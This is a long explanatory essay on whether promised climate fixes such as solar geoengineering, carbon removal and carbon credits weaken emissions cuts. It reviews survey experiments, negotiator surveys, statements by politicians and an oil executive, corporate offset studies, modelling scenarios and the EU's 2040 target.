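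People seem to have treated the green energy nudge as a substitute for the carbon tax. Offering the nudge lowered support for the tax from 45% to 26%. To test whether people dislike adopting two policies at once, the researchers offered some respondents an unrelated nudge, automatic enrollment in a pension plan, and support for the tax stayed at 44%. Hearing about the tax first did not reduce support for the green energy nudge.

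The effect also appeared among people trained in public policy. Among 641 graduates of an American school of public policy, 76% supported the tax when asked about it first, and 59% did when asked about the nudge first. More than half had held jobs in which they influenced policy, and support fell in this group too. The graduates are closer to real decision-makers than the students and online workers who played the games, but they too were answering hypothetical questions.

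Some of this substitution was a mistake by the test set out earlier, because respondents in the first experiment expected too much of the nudge. They rated it about as effective as the tax, even though the tax would reduce emissions far more. But support for the tax also fell among people who knew it was more effective, so misjudging the nudge cannot be the whole explanation. Those people may have welcomed an excuse to avoid the tax's cost.

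In the last experiment, the researchers tried two ways of removing the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first, a difference just short of statistical significance. It rose to 72% when the description of the nudge also said that its total effect would be small and that most emissions came from other sources. It rose to 73% when people were instead told that the government could use carbon tax revenue to lower other taxes. Neither message reduced support for the nudge.

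The experiment did not show that both messages work by correcting a false hope. A promise of lower taxes might make a carbon tax more popular even with people who had never heard of the nudge, and the researchers had no group with which to test this. The message about the nudge's small effect is more relevant to climate fixes because it corrected the belief that could lead people to rely too much on the nudge. It also gave them a sense of scale, unlike the slogan that the world needs "both" carbon removal and emissions cuts.

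The nudge fits the pattern in the 2026 game. It was cheap and harmless, most people expected it to work, and nobody had to worry about a neighbour using it. Support for the costly policy fell. In the games with risky solar geoengineering, people had something to fear and spent more on prevention. The comparison is loose because the nudge experiments measured opinions about a tax, while the games measured spending in a group. Even so, it suggests that a fix is most likely to weaken precaution when people find it reassuring.

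### From players to governments and companies

Andrews and colleagues regard the simplicity of their games as a strength. Researchers choose the rules, so they know what every player stands to gain or lose, which they could never know about a real government. Games are therefore good at showing whether a particular change, such as better odds, alters what people do, but they aren't good at predicting how large the effect would be among governments negotiating over trillions of dollars.

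Players also suffered the consequences of their own decisions within the hour. Governments can leave much of the damage to others, so they are more tempted to rely on a doubtful fix. Most players knew the true odds, or at least the possible ones, and the fix was ready as soon as someone chose to use it. Governments have to rely on estimates from people who may be selling the technology, which may not exist for decades.

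Players in the games with solar geoengineering also could not bargain, sign agreements or punish those who gave too little. It is unclear whether this makes the results too pessimistic or too optimistic about states. *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, by McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, uses a mathematical model of treaties to show that when one country could deploy solar geoengineering alone, countries acting without cooperation may cut emissions either more or less, depending on how much damage that country would do to the others. The model assumes that every country calculates perfectly, so the uncertainty about states doesn't come only from using students as stand-ins.

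The players in these experiments resemble companies even less. A player who keeps tokens back is free-riding, as a polluting firm does, but no player could profit by persuading the others that the fix was better than it was, as an oil company might. People contributed less when they had good reason to think the fix was effective and certain, so anyone who wants weaker emissions cuts has a motive to make a fix look effective and certain.

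## How negotiators, governments and companies respond

Ordinary people don't set carbon taxes or decide where to drill for oil. Surveys of the public may therefore be testing the wrong people.

The Chicago survey experiment, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), concluded that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research, as long as the public hears realistic messages. Olaf Corry, writing in an online discussion group on geoengineering, called this "a huge leap". He pointed out that a substantial majority of Americans already tell pollsters they want faster emissions cuts, and he expected elites to have more say than the public over solar geoengineering. Douglas MacMartin, who models solar geoengineering, agreed that opinion surveys are a poor guide to what governments do, citing gun control measures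 that fail despite more than 80% support in surveys. But he doubted that many people would see particles in the stratosphere as a reason to stop cutting emissions.

Another participant, Michael MacCracken, thought the danger had shrunk because wind and solar power are now the cheapest sources of electricity. Corry replied that oil and gas companies still have large investments to protect, high short-term profits and better political connections than their competitors. Both points have some merit. A promised fix gives nobody a reason to keep an expensive coal plant open, but it could still discourage emissions cuts where they remain costly, as in aviation.

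Corry's objection limits what the survey experiments can show, but it doesn't refute them, because they were testing for public complacency. It also doesn't show that officials and companies actually respond to a technical fix by cutting emissions less.

### What climate negotiators expect

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2024), in *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification*, surveyed people much closer to the decisions. They invited 22,760 people who had registered for the UN climate summits in Glasgow and Sharm el-Sheikh, including country representatives and observers from other organisations. Of those with working email addresses, 871 (4.4%) took part.

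The researchers asked what would happen if countries formally included stratospheric particles in the UN climate talks. On the emissions targets of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, the most common answer was that the world would become less likely to meet them (46.2%). Larger shares expected more conflict between countries (65.8%) and a greater chance that someone would use the technology (61.4%).

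Respondents also said whether they would support using the particles in a climate emergency. Among opponents, 81% thought it too risky and 68% thought it would displace emissions cuts. Among supporters, 61% thought it would allow more time to reduce emissions, and only 28% mentioned its low cost.

These answers are forecasts about a hypothetical situation, and Cherry and colleagues acknowledge that they are speculative. Delegates know climate talks well, but they have never seen governments bargain over solar geoengineering at a summit. They could be overestimating complacency, as the "policymakers" in the laboratory game seemed to do when they expected more of it than the citizens showed.

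The forecast also combines several possible causes. A delegate might expect countries to miss the Paris targets because disputes about who controls the technology would dominate the talks, not because any government had decided to cut emissions less. The 68% figure is more specific, but it comes only from people who opposed emergency use and were explaining why.

Delegates from richer countries were less likely than delegates from poorer ones to think that including the technology would help meet the targets. We might expect closer agreement if their answers reflected inside knowledge of how governments behave. The answers may partly reflect how much each group likes the technology, since delegates from poorer countries also supported it more. In Baum and colleagues' 30-country survey of the public, by contrast, people in poorer countries were more worried about weaker emissions cuts.

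With so few replies, people with strong views may also be over-represented. Cherry and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their results resemble those of earlier surveys, but those surveys could have the same bias if they sampled the same kind of people.

The forecasts could affect policy even if they are wrong. A negotiator who expects other countries to relax their emissions cuts may offer less in return or try to keep solar geoengineering off the agenda. Finding out which happens would require records of what negotiators did before and after the subject came up.

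### Two histories offered as reassurance

In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, Bodansky and Parker (2021) argue that two past episodes count against the fear that research into solar geoengineering weakens emissions cuts. Both support such research.

Iron fertilisation means adding iron to parts of the open ocean where algae grow slowly for lack of it. The algae then grow faster and absorb carbon dioxide, and when they die some of that carbon sinks to the depths. After scientists proposed the idea in 1988, critics warned that even safe experiments would create moral hazard. Researchers later carried out more than a dozen experiments at sea, which cast doubt on how well the method stored carbon and raised concerns about side effects. Policymakers and funders turned to other kinds of carbon removal. Bodansky and Parker conclude that research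 can reduce moral hazard by showing that a proposed fix is weak.

The toy model used earlier shows that research can lead to smaller emissions cuts as well as larger ones. With an even chance that the fix works, the planner cuts emissions by 0.4 at an expected cost of 0.18. Suppose research first reveals whether it works. If it doesn't, the planner raises cuts to 0.5, and if it does, lowers them to 0.3. Expected cost falls to 0.17, so the research is worthwhile, and cuts still average 0.4. Research on iron fertilisation brought bad news, so it can't show how governments would respond to good news about another technology. Bodansky and Parker accept that research on stratospheric particles might turn out differently.

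The iron experiments also provide little evidence about emissions cuts, because Bodansky and Parker trace enthusiasm for the method, not what countries did about fossil fuels while it looked promising. When policymakers lost interest in iron, they turned to other forms of carbon removal, so if they had been relying on a future fix, they may have continued to do so.

Their other case is Britain in the 2010s. The Royal Society's 2009 report gave the government a detailed account of solar geoengineering and recommended £100 million for research into climate intervention in Britain alone. A parliamentary committee held an inquiry, and Britain funded three research projects. The projects ended in 2014 and nobody had renewed them when Bodansky and Parker wrote, even though the Conservatives, who led the government for most of the decade, might have been expected to prefer an engineering solution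 to regulation. British emissions fell by more than 30% after the report, and in 2019 Britain became the first major economy to adopt a legally binding net zero target.

This is reasonable evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that politicians will give up on emissions cuts once respectable scientists tell them about a fix. It can't rule out a smaller effect. If emissions would otherwise have fallen by 35%, a 30% fall would mean the prospect of a fix had reduced Britain's emissions cut by a seventh. Bodansky and Parker admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the report, and say it might equally have spurred the government to do more.

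Comparing Britain with similar countries whose governments had heard less about solar geoengineering would help, although those countries would differ in other ways too. Britain also never came close to having a usable technology, so the case shows how one government behaved when a fix was a research topic. A working system that a finance minister could include in a budget would be a much stronger temptation.

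### Politicians who offer a fix as an alternative

Some people have openly presented a technical fix as a reason to reject emissions cuts or keep producing fossil fuels. Quoting them can show that they made the argument, but it can't show that the fix weakened cuts, because they might have opposed cuts anyway.

Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the US House, said in 2008 that geoengineering held the promise of "addressing global warming concerns for just a few billion dollars a year". The Christian Science Monitor's *Using geo engineering to combat global warming* quotes this from ThinkProgress, a website critical of him. In a longer quotation in Consortium News, he contrasted this with "penalizing ordinary" Americans, so he was offering geoengineering as an alternative to costly climate policy.

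Gingrich was open to some kinds of emissions cuts at the time. In 2007 he had called for urgent steps to reduce carbon in the atmosphere, according to ThinkProgress' *Eco-fraud Gingrich flip-flops on CO2 emissions*. He also said he would "strongly support" cap-and-trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits, if it came with tax incentives, according to FactCheck.org's *Gingrich On Climate Change*. The article adds that he never favoured the Democrats' version.

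In 2009 he opposed the Democrats' climate bill in Congress. Parry (2009), in *Fact Check from Climate Hearings*, quotes him complaining that the bill did too little to encourage innovation. But he said he might accept cap-and-trade for the 2,000 most polluting places if it came with support for nuclear power and "green coal".

Gingrich preferred incentives to penalties both before and after he praised geoengineering, so he would probably have opposed the bill anyway. He later stopped asserting that humans are warming the planet, which he would have had no need to do if he had been relying on geoengineering to solve the problem.

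American think tanks made similar arguments at the time. In November 2008 David Schnare of the Thomas Jefferson Institute presented geoengineering as a way to break political roadblocks. The institute's summary of his talk, *Geoengineering and the Four Climate Change Truths*, accuses environmentalists of using the climate to force "centralized governmental policies" on the country. His objection to those policies doesn't depend on geoengineering. Earlier that year Pete Geddes, writing for the National Center for Policy Analysis (2008), called for new approaches from science and engineering because he thought the fight against warming would probably be lost if it required large cuts in carbon dioxide. The British workshop participants who chose large amounts of carbon removal were similarly pessimistic about cuts.

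Even if the promise of a fix changed none of these speakers' minds, they may have given undecided politicians a respectable reason to vote against emissions cuts. Proving that would require evidence about the listeners, such as how legislators voted after hearing the argument.

### An oil company that wants carbon removal

Occidental Petroleum, an American oil company, is building plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air. It can earn money by storing the gas underground, or it can inject it into an old oil field to force out more oil. Its chief executive, Vicki Hollub, prefers the second use. She says the company can produce a "net zero" barrel of oil because the captured carbon dioxide would cancel out what the oil releases. She told the US radio network NPR that, on those terms, there is "no reason not to produce oil and gas forever" (*Oil company plans to have machines suck carbon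 from the sky*, HPPR, 2023).

In a version of the interview broadcast by WYSO (2023), the interviewer asked Hollub whether she was describing a future with more oil and gas, balanced by an equal increase in carbon removal. "That's exactly right," she replied. She was therefore openly proposing carbon removal as a replacement for cutting fossil fuel use.

But Hollub also defends oil without mentioning carbon removal. In an interview reported by Fortune (2022), she said that even with a determined shift to alternatives, the world would want 60 to 70 million barrels a day in 2040, but that producers could supply only 27 million without new investment. At a later event reported by Hart Energy, she said she found it hard to understand why people believe fossil fuels should be phased out as fast as possible. An oil executive with these views would want to keep drilling even if no one could capture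 carbon from the air.

Carbon removal could still change how much oil the company produces. In February 2025 Hollub told analysts that carbon dioxide from the air could help the United States extract another 50 to 70 billion barrels, according to Argus Media's *CO2 capture would extend US energy independence* (2025). Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning that much would release 20 to 28 billion tonnes. Companies would have to capture and permanently store at least as much from the air to offset these emissions.

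The captured gas physically helps bring up the oil, so this effect doesn't depend on anyone becoming complacent or believing a misleading argument. The total effect on emissions is harder to judge, because the extra barrels might partly replace oil from elsewhere. Oil companies also already inject carbon dioxide taken from natural underground deposits, and using gas from the air instead would lower the net emissions from barrels they were going to produce anyway.

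Hollub also said that the projects still needed tax subsidies, which the Trump administration had put at risk. Governments therefore have some power over what kind of carbon removal they pay for. For example, they could support permanent storage without supporting oil production.

Recent advocates of solar geoengineering have been more cautious. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) summarised a report from the American Council for Capital Formation, led by George David Banks, a former climate adviser to President Trump. The report called for American leadership in research and regulation, mainly because China might otherwise move first. As summarised, it did not propose solar geoengineering as a reason to cut emissions less. In the same month the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, supported research but said the technology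 could not replace decarbonisation.

Low (2026) argues in *The changing shape of climate technofixes* that many promoters of speculative climate technologies are also making the crisis worse. Hollub's statements fit this argument, but a promoter's interest in continued emissions does not show how much higher emissions will be as a result.

### Companies that buy carbon credits

Companies can already buy carbon credits as a substitute for cutting their own emissions, so researchers can try to measure the effect. A credit represents one tonne of greenhouse gas that someone else has avoided emitting or has removed from the air. A company that "retires" a credit uses it up, usually to claim that it has offset a tonne of its own emissions.

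Many carbon credits pay for renewable energy, more efficient appliances or the protection of existing forests, none of which removes carbon dioxide from the air the way a capture plant does. Evidence about credits can therefore show whether companies cut their emissions less when they have a cheap substitute, but not how they would respond to the promise of future removal.

Industry studies suggest that companies that buy carbon credits cut their own emissions faster than those that don't. Sylvera, which rates credits, compared 102 large companies and found that buyers cut emissions by 6.2% a year and non-buyers by 3.4%. MSCI, a financial data company, studied 2,665 companies and found typical cuts of 3.6% a year among substantial users of credits and 1.5% among non-users.

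Lauer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) examined these studies in *Correlation or Causation?* for Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group. They explain that the comparison has a selection problem, because companies choose whether to buy credits, and those that do may differ in ways that also affect their emissions.

Suppose there are 100 banks, which can easily cut emissions by 6% a year, and 100 steelmakers, which can manage only 2%. Buying carbon credits doesn't change how much either group cuts, but banks are more likely to buy them.

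| | Cuts per year | Buy credits | Don't buy credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 6% | 80 | 20 |
| Steelmakers | 2% | 20 | 80 |
| Average cut in each group | – | 5.2% | 2.8% |

Buyers seem to cut emissions almost twice as fast as non-buyers, even though the credits had no effect. If credits made each buyer cut by one percentage point less, buyers would still cut faster, by 4.2% compared with 2.8%. The bias could also make harmless credits look harmful, if steelmakers bought more of them because they found cuts difficult.

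The industry results show signs of this problem. The gap Sylvera found narrowed when the company left out airlines, whose emissions fell during the Covid pandemic because they flew less. In the MSCI study, the gap was not statistically significant in several sectors, including energy and utilities. Lauer and colleagues conclude that none of the studies they reviewed establishes whether credits cause companies to cut emissions more or less.

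### No clear difference among heavy polluters

Stolz and Probst (2025), in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, reduced part of the selection problem by comparing companies in just three polluting industries: oil and gas, airlines and carmaking. The 89 companies they studied together retired about a quarter of all voluntary credits in 2022. After adjusting for size, industry and location, they found that companies that used more credits had not cut their direct emissions significantly faster or slower than the others, or set significantly stronger or weaker targets.

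A study of so few companies can miss a modest effect, as Stolz and Probst acknowledge. They also compared the credits companies retired in the 2023 reporting round with the change in emissions over roughly the previous five years, so they did not test whether buying credits slowed later cuts.

Their figures on spending are more persuasive. easyJet and Delta Air Lines spent the most on credits relative to their capital investment, at 2.7% and 1.8%. Shell spent at most 0.25%. For most companies, putting all their credit money into cutting their own emissions instead would have made little difference.

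Delta was an exception. In 2020 it promised to spend $1 billion over ten years on becoming carbon neutral, a budget that covered both carbon credits and cuts to its own emissions. It spent $284 million on credits in three years, which would have left only $16 million for everything else in that time if the budget had been spread evenly. Delta later recognised that it would need more money to meet its targets, so the budget may not have been a firm limit. When easyJet ended its large offsetting programme, it said it would redirect the money to reducing emissions from its own operations.

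Credits can also replace cuts when a company counts them towards its target, as the oil and gas companies Shell, Eni and Inpex all allow. If a company has promised to reduce net emissions by 30 units and buys 10 credits, it needs to cut only 20 units itself. But Lauer and colleagues point out that some companies might set a weaker target, or none, if they couldn't use credits. A company that would have promised 15 units without credits still cuts more by promising 30 and buying 10. To tell whether credits reduced a company's cuts, we need to know what it would have promised without them.

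### A sudden change in company ratings

Kim, Li and Wu (2026), in *Carbon Offsets*, avoided part of the selection problem by using a change in company ratings. At the end of 2018 Sustainalytics, which rates companies on environmental, social and governance standards, changed its scoring method. The average company moved by 20 percentiles in its industry's rankings. A downgraded company now had a stronger reason to look greener, though it had not necessarily done anything differently.

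Downgraded companies that would have found it expensive to cut emissions bought more credits instead. Compared with similar companies that were not downgraded, they offset an additional 41% to 57% of their 2018 direct emissions. Companies that could cut their own emissions more cheaply tended to do so. Heavy polluters in closely regulated industries also made direct cuts and did not increase their use of credits.

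This is better evidence than a simple comparison of buyers and non-buyers that companies choose credits as a substitute for cutting emissions. But the ratings change altered the pressure on companies, not the availability of credits, so it can't show what those companies would have done without credits. Some might have cut their emissions at great expense, while others might have accepted the lower rating.

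The damage to the climate may also be smaller than the percentages suggest. The industries that offset a large share of their emissions are mainly ones that emit little, such as finance and services. In oil and gas, utilities and transport as a whole, the share offset is close to zero.

Kim and colleagues found that cutting a tonne of emissions internally cost, on average, forty times as much as buying a credit. Choosing credits would be a reasonable trade-off if each one prevented or removed a tonne of emissions, but 70% of the credits cost less than $4, and the average rated credit was of low quality. Companies without a board committee or similar oversight of climate policy increased their use of credits without becoming more likely to choose good ones.

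Downgraded companies that used low-quality carbon credits saw their ratings and their share of institutional investors recover, much as companies that cut their own emissions did. A manager who doubts that a credit works may therefore have good reason to buy it, because the company's reputation improves while others bear the damage if the credit is worthless. This is closer to moral hazard in the insurance sense than most public responses to geoengineering are.

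So far most companies have bought these credits voluntarily. The effect could be larger where governments accept credits in place of legally required cuts, as they do to some extent in California, South Korea, Colombia and South Africa. If a law limits a company to 100 units of emissions but lets it emit 10 more if it buys 10 credits, and only 4 of those credits are genuine, the company's net emissions are 6 units above the limit.

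Probst also co-wrote a 2025 commentary in *Nature* that calls for governments to phase out offsets from national carbon markets. *How offsets are hampering decarbonisation and undermining carbon markets*, a summary from the German climate research institute PIK, adds that if governments allow any credits, they should accept only durable removal, and only for hard-to-cut emissions. This is compatible with Probst's finding that voluntary credits play a negligible role, since companies have more to gain from a weak credit when it lets them avoid a legal obligation.

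## Emissions plans that rely on future carbon removal

Emissions plans often count on carbon removal that nobody will attempt for decades, whereas a company that buys a carbon credit is paying for something that has supposedly already happened. *Mitigation deterrence effects of GGRs* (2020), from Lancaster University's AMDEG project, compares the temptation to emit more because of carbon removal to having "that extra doughnut after your healthy run". In an emissions plan, though, the extra emissions come first, and the removal may be forty years away.

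### How a promise slows cuts on paper

Governments take much of their long-range advice from integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and the climate in one computer program. Modellers usually fix a temperature limit and look for the cheapest way to meet it. Future removal slows present cuts in four steps:

1. Modellers turn the temperature limit into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit.
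2. They count a tonne removed later as equal to a tonne never emitted, so every tonne of expected removal makes room for another tonne of emissions.
3. They compare the cost of cutting a tonne now with the cost of removing one later, and give the later cost less weight. Economists call this discounting.
4. Where removal looks cheaper, the plan postpones the cut. Warming may exceed the limit for some decades and then come back down, but the plan still meets its target in 2100.

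Suppose cutting one more tonne of emissions costs $200 today. Removing a tonne costs $600, but modellers assume that this price will halve over the next 50 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, paying $300 in 50 years is equivalent to paying $26 now, so removal is cheaper than cutting. It would be cheaper even if the price stayed at $600, which is equivalent to $52 now. At a discount rate of 1%, removal is equivalent to $182 now if the price halves and $365 if it doesn't change. The choice then depends on the predicted fall in price, which nobody can check for decades.

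Discounting has a sensible basis, since $26 invested at 5% a year grows to about $300 in 50 years. But the money will pay for removal only if someone sets it aside, and publishing a plan doesn't make anyone do that.

A minister can follow such a plan and be as worried about the climate as ever, so surveys would detect no complacency.

### The bet inside the scenarios

Anderson and Peters (2016) wrote in the *Science* article *The trouble with negative emissions* that few policymakers understood how much removal these models assumed. They examined 76 scenarios with at least a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Most left a budget of 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2016 until temperatures peaked, or 15 to 30 years of emissions at the then-current rate. In many, removal was about as large as the remaining budget, so it roughly doubled what people could emit.

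Most of the removal in the scenarios came from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. This typically required crops covering one to two times the area of India, and some scenarios had the technology in widespread use by 2030. When Anderson and Peters wrote, there was one large demonstration plant.

They thought the weaker cuts would lead to a small and temporary overshoot if removal worked as modelled, but that if it failed, temperatures could rise towards 4°C and poor communities that had emitted little would suffer most. They called relying on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" and wanted governments to plan their emissions cuts as if removal would not work at scale.

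Critics replied in *Science* that this would sideline useful technologies. According to a summary of the exchange by Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign website, they compared removal to a life preserver, worth throwing to a drowning person even if it may not save them. Anderson and Peters answered that the world was letting someone jump into a torrent on the promise of a rescue technology nobody had developed.

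The two sides were partly talking about different decisions. Anderson and Peters supported research into removal and possibly its use, but they objected to counting on it when deciding how much to emit. Still, they recommended planning for no removal at all. Under the earlier test for reasonable reliance, that comes close to the best choice only if removal will probably fail or if failure would do exceptionally severe damage.

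### How much expected removal slows cuts

*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant, 2021) simulates the same decade with and without the promise of carbon removal, for a warming limit of 1.75°C. The table gives carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 on the cheapest path, in billions of tonnes.

| Discount rate | With removal later | Without removal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
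| 1% | 20.1 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| 3% | 24.2 | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 28.6 | 12.1 | 16.5 |

The discount rate barely affects the timing of emissions cuts without carbon removal, because the carbon budget is so tight that cuts have to come early anyway. If removal is available, a high rate delays the cuts. At a 5% discount rate, the world adds 330 gigawatts of renewable capacity a year in the 2020s if it expects removal and 930 gigawatts if it doesn't.

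The slower path has advantages. Limiting warming without removal costs an average of about 3% of world output over the century, compared with 1% with removal, and the cost peaks at 5% to 6% in the mid-2030s. Grant acknowledged that the rapid change needed without removal could hurt poorer households and regions.

All these figures assume that planners know whether removal will work. Grant then introduced a 20% chance that removal would fail, which planners would discover only after 2030. This lowered the best level of emissions in 2030 for the 1.75°C limit to about 12 billion tonnes, as low as if removal had been impossible. Across the limits studied, the extra cuts ranged from 3 to 17 billion tonnes.

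A planner in the toy model used earlier would react much less to the risk of failure. With an 80% chance of success, the best level of cuts is 0.34, only slightly above the 0.3 that is best when the fix is certain to work. Planners in Grant's model react more because Grant treated the temperature limit as absolute. If removal failed after a decade of slow cuts, no path in that model could still meet 1.75°C, so planners had to prepare even for an unlikely failure. Under a 2°C limit, late action could still succeed, though at a high cost, and the chance of failure had less effect on early cuts. Grant's largest figure therefore applies to people who regard exceeding 1.75°C as unacceptable, while people who regard it as very harmful but not unacceptable would make smaller cuts.

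Grant also simulated governments that, every decade, count on carbon removal arriving in the next one, even though it never does. By 2100, warming in this simulation exceeds the limit by 0.2°C to 0.3°C.

### What missing removal does to the climate

Suppose a plan counts on removing 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 30 years, or 150 billion tonnes in all, and governments allow the same amount of extra emissions. If only a fifth of the removal happens, 120 billion tonnes of those emissions remain in the air. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so the shortfall adds about 0.05°C.

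The warming caused by each tonne is uncertain, and a reasonable range for this shortfall is about 0.02°C to 0.08°C. The calculation also leaves out several things:

- **Removal that never replaced a cut.** Planners intend some removal for emissions that nobody yet knows how to eliminate. If 70% of the missing removal had replaced possible cuts, mitigation deterrence would account for 84 billion tonnes, or about 0.04°C.
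- **What happens after year 30.** If net emissions stay 4 billion tonnes a year above the plan, they add almost another 0.02°C each decade.
- **Differences between removing and not emitting.** A forest can burn, and it may be darker than the land it replaced and absorb more sunlight.
- **Other pollution.** Coal mines and gas fields that stay open because of the plan also leak methane.
- **Several parties counting the same removal.** Volunteers might plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes. If the volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a buyer of credits each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes, the trees have excused 400 tonnes of emissions.
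- **Corrections.** Governments could notice the shortfall after ten years and cut emissions faster.

Most of these omissions make the calculation too optimistic, and a worst-case estimate from Lancaster gives a much larger figure. For plans that aim at 1.5°C, it puts the extra warming at 0.6°C to 0.9°C with a middle estimate of how strongly temperatures respond to carbon dioxide, and at up to 1.4°C with a high one. It adds together three amounts of carbon dioxide up to 2100:

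- 180 to 840 billion tonnes because 70% of the promised removal replaces emissions cuts and then none of it arrives
- 90 to 490 billion tonnes from side effects, mainly oil extracted with captured carbon dioxide and land cleared for energy crops
- 670 to 1,090 billion tonnes because companies and governments abandon expensive cuts in the vague expectation that removal will be cheaper

The total is about 1,360 to 2,000 billion tonnes. The first and third amounts can't both be at their highest, because a plan that relies on less removal must include more emissions cuts, and someone could abandon those cuts.

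The third amount makes up about four-fifths of the lower total and has the weakest support. It assumes that every remaining emissions cut costing more than $100 a tonne is lost, which nobody has observed. The first two amounts are also hard to combine, since oil companies can't use captured gas from removal plants that are never built. It is unlikely that all three would happen in full, so the estimate shows how bad mitigation deterrence could become but is of little use for predicting its actual size.

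### Planned and delivered removal

*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that people remove 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 5% of what they emit. Forests, soils and wood products account for 99.9% of this removal. Newer methods, such as biochar and direct air capture, remove about 2 million tonnes a year.

Developers of these newer methods have built only 20% of the capacity they planned for recent years. Companies have announced 42 million tonnes of annual capacity for 2030, but existing projects and those under construction total 8.4 million. The most ambitious scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C need 70 million.

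It is therefore realistic to expect new technologies to remove a fifth of the planned amount, as in the calculation above. That would be too pessimistic for a plan that relied mainly on forests, because forests already remove more than the 1 billion tonnes a year delivered in that example.

The newer methods have been growing by 40% a year. At that rate they would remove about 11 million tonnes in 2030, and reaching 70 million would require them to double every year. The scenarios also require them to remove 3.5 billion tonnes in 2050, which would take growth of about 35% a year for 25 years. Edwards and colleagues say the necessary growth lies between the rates achieved by solar panels and electric cars, the fastest-growing climate technologies so far. Such growth is possible, but a plan that depends on it assumes that carbon removal will be an exceptional industrial success.

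Government pledges cover all kinds of removal. The table compares them with the same scenarios, in billions of tonnes a year.

| Year | Country pledges | Most ambitious 1.5°C scenarios | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 2035 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 2050 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

Governments pledge much less carbon removal than the scenarios include, so their pledges are not the clearest case of over-reliance. Even these pledges may be too high, because a promise for 2050 requires very little of today's ministers. The greater danger is that a government will cite the scenarios as proof that 1.5°C is still achievable without committing to the removal they include.

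Reliance on future removal explains at most part of the delay in cutting emissions. Grant's planner, who was certain that removal would work and discounted the future at 5%, still cut emissions by a quarter during the 2020s. Even that much trust in removal can't explain why actual emissions have kept growing.

### A succession of promises

Carbon removal may be only the latest technology to make delaying emissions cuts look acceptable. McLaren and Markusson's *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* describes how governments have repeatedly changed both how they express their climate goals and which technologies they expect to rely on.

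At the Rio summit in 1992, governments promised to stabilise greenhouse gases, with hopes resting on nuclear power, energy efficiency and forests. Around the Kyoto agreement of 1997, targets became percentage cuts, and carbon capture at power stations promised to make coal acceptable. By the Copenhagen summit of 2009, the debate was about the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and modellers had begun to include bioenergy with carbon capture as a way to lower that concentration later. Carbon budgets came next and made removal look even more useful, because it could offset emissions above the budget. Since the Paris Agreement of 2015, targets have been set as temperatures, and models have relied on still more removal. McLaren and Markusson expected modellers to turn next to solar geoengineering, because it acts on temperature directly.

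They argue that a technology first enters the models as a cheaper way to meet a target. Governments then postpone costly measures, emissions continue, and soon the target cannot be met without the technology. Edwards and colleagues describe the physical side of the same trap, in which delaying emissions cuts by ten years would greatly increase the carbon removal needed to meet the Paris goals.

McLaren and Markusson think scientists can make a promise in good faith and see only in hindsight that it encouraged delay. Their most concrete example is "CCS-readiness". Developers described new fossil fuel power stations as ready for carbon capture, which helped the stations get built, but large-scale capture never followed.

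The history is consistent with mitigation deterrence, but governments reluctant to pay for deep cuts might have found another excuse without these technologies. McLaren and Markusson partly accept this, since they say politics created the demand for the promises as well as responding to them. Most of their national examples also come from Britain, which cut its emissions substantially in these years. The power stations are better evidence than the general pattern because a promise affected a particular decision, but we would still need to know how many stations officials would have rejected without the promise.

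### Why scholars disagree about the evidence

Carton, Hougaard and colleagues reviewed the research in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (2023). They found that scholars commonly recognise mitigation deterrence in models but disagree about whether it happens in the real world. They trace the disagreement to two approaches, which they call individualistic and structural.

Researchers who take the individualistic approach define the effect narrowly, as a change in what particular people choose once they know about carbon removal. So they look for an estimate of what the same people would have done without the promise of removal. The survey experiments estimate this with a comparison group, and most found little effect.

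Researchers who take the structural approach study how carbon removal fits the interests of oil companies, the assumptions of modellers and the habits of governments. They accept evidence that the promise of removal shaped a policy, such as a law that credits future removal or a company strategy that uses it to justify new oil wells. Carton and colleagues favour this approach, arguing that narrow definitions leave out the political and economic setting in which removal develops, and call for more empirical studies of that setting.

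For events such as the Paris negotiations, it can be impossible to measure what would have happened without the promise of carbon removal. But with a looser standard, no outcome could count against the theory if weak emissions cuts are taken to show that promises caused delay, and strong cuts to show only that the promises were resisted. A structural account becomes convincing when it makes a prediction that could turn out false, such as that governments that remove a technology from their plans will then tighten their targets for cuts.

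To say how much removal has raised emissions, we need to estimate what they would have been without it. The earlier test for over-reliance doesn't need this estimate. Records of how officials wrote the plan can show whether they would otherwise have chosen stronger cuts, but seldom how much stronger.

### Removals and credits in the EU's 2040 target

Both approaches could be tested on the European Union's new emissions target. On 5 March 2026, its member governments adopted a binding goal of cutting net greenhouse gas emissions by 90% from 1990 levels by 2040. The European Parliament's *EU climate law* explains that, from 2036, up to five percentage points of this cut can come from international credits, which pay for reductions in other countries. The EU must therefore cut its own net emissions by at least 85%.

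The law foresees that operators in the EU's Emissions Trading System, which makes power stations and factories pay for their emissions, could use permanent carbon removals made inside the EU to compensate for emissions that are hard to eliminate. International credits can't be used in the system, according to ESG Today's *EU Lawmakers Approve Target to Reduce Emissions 90% by 2040*.

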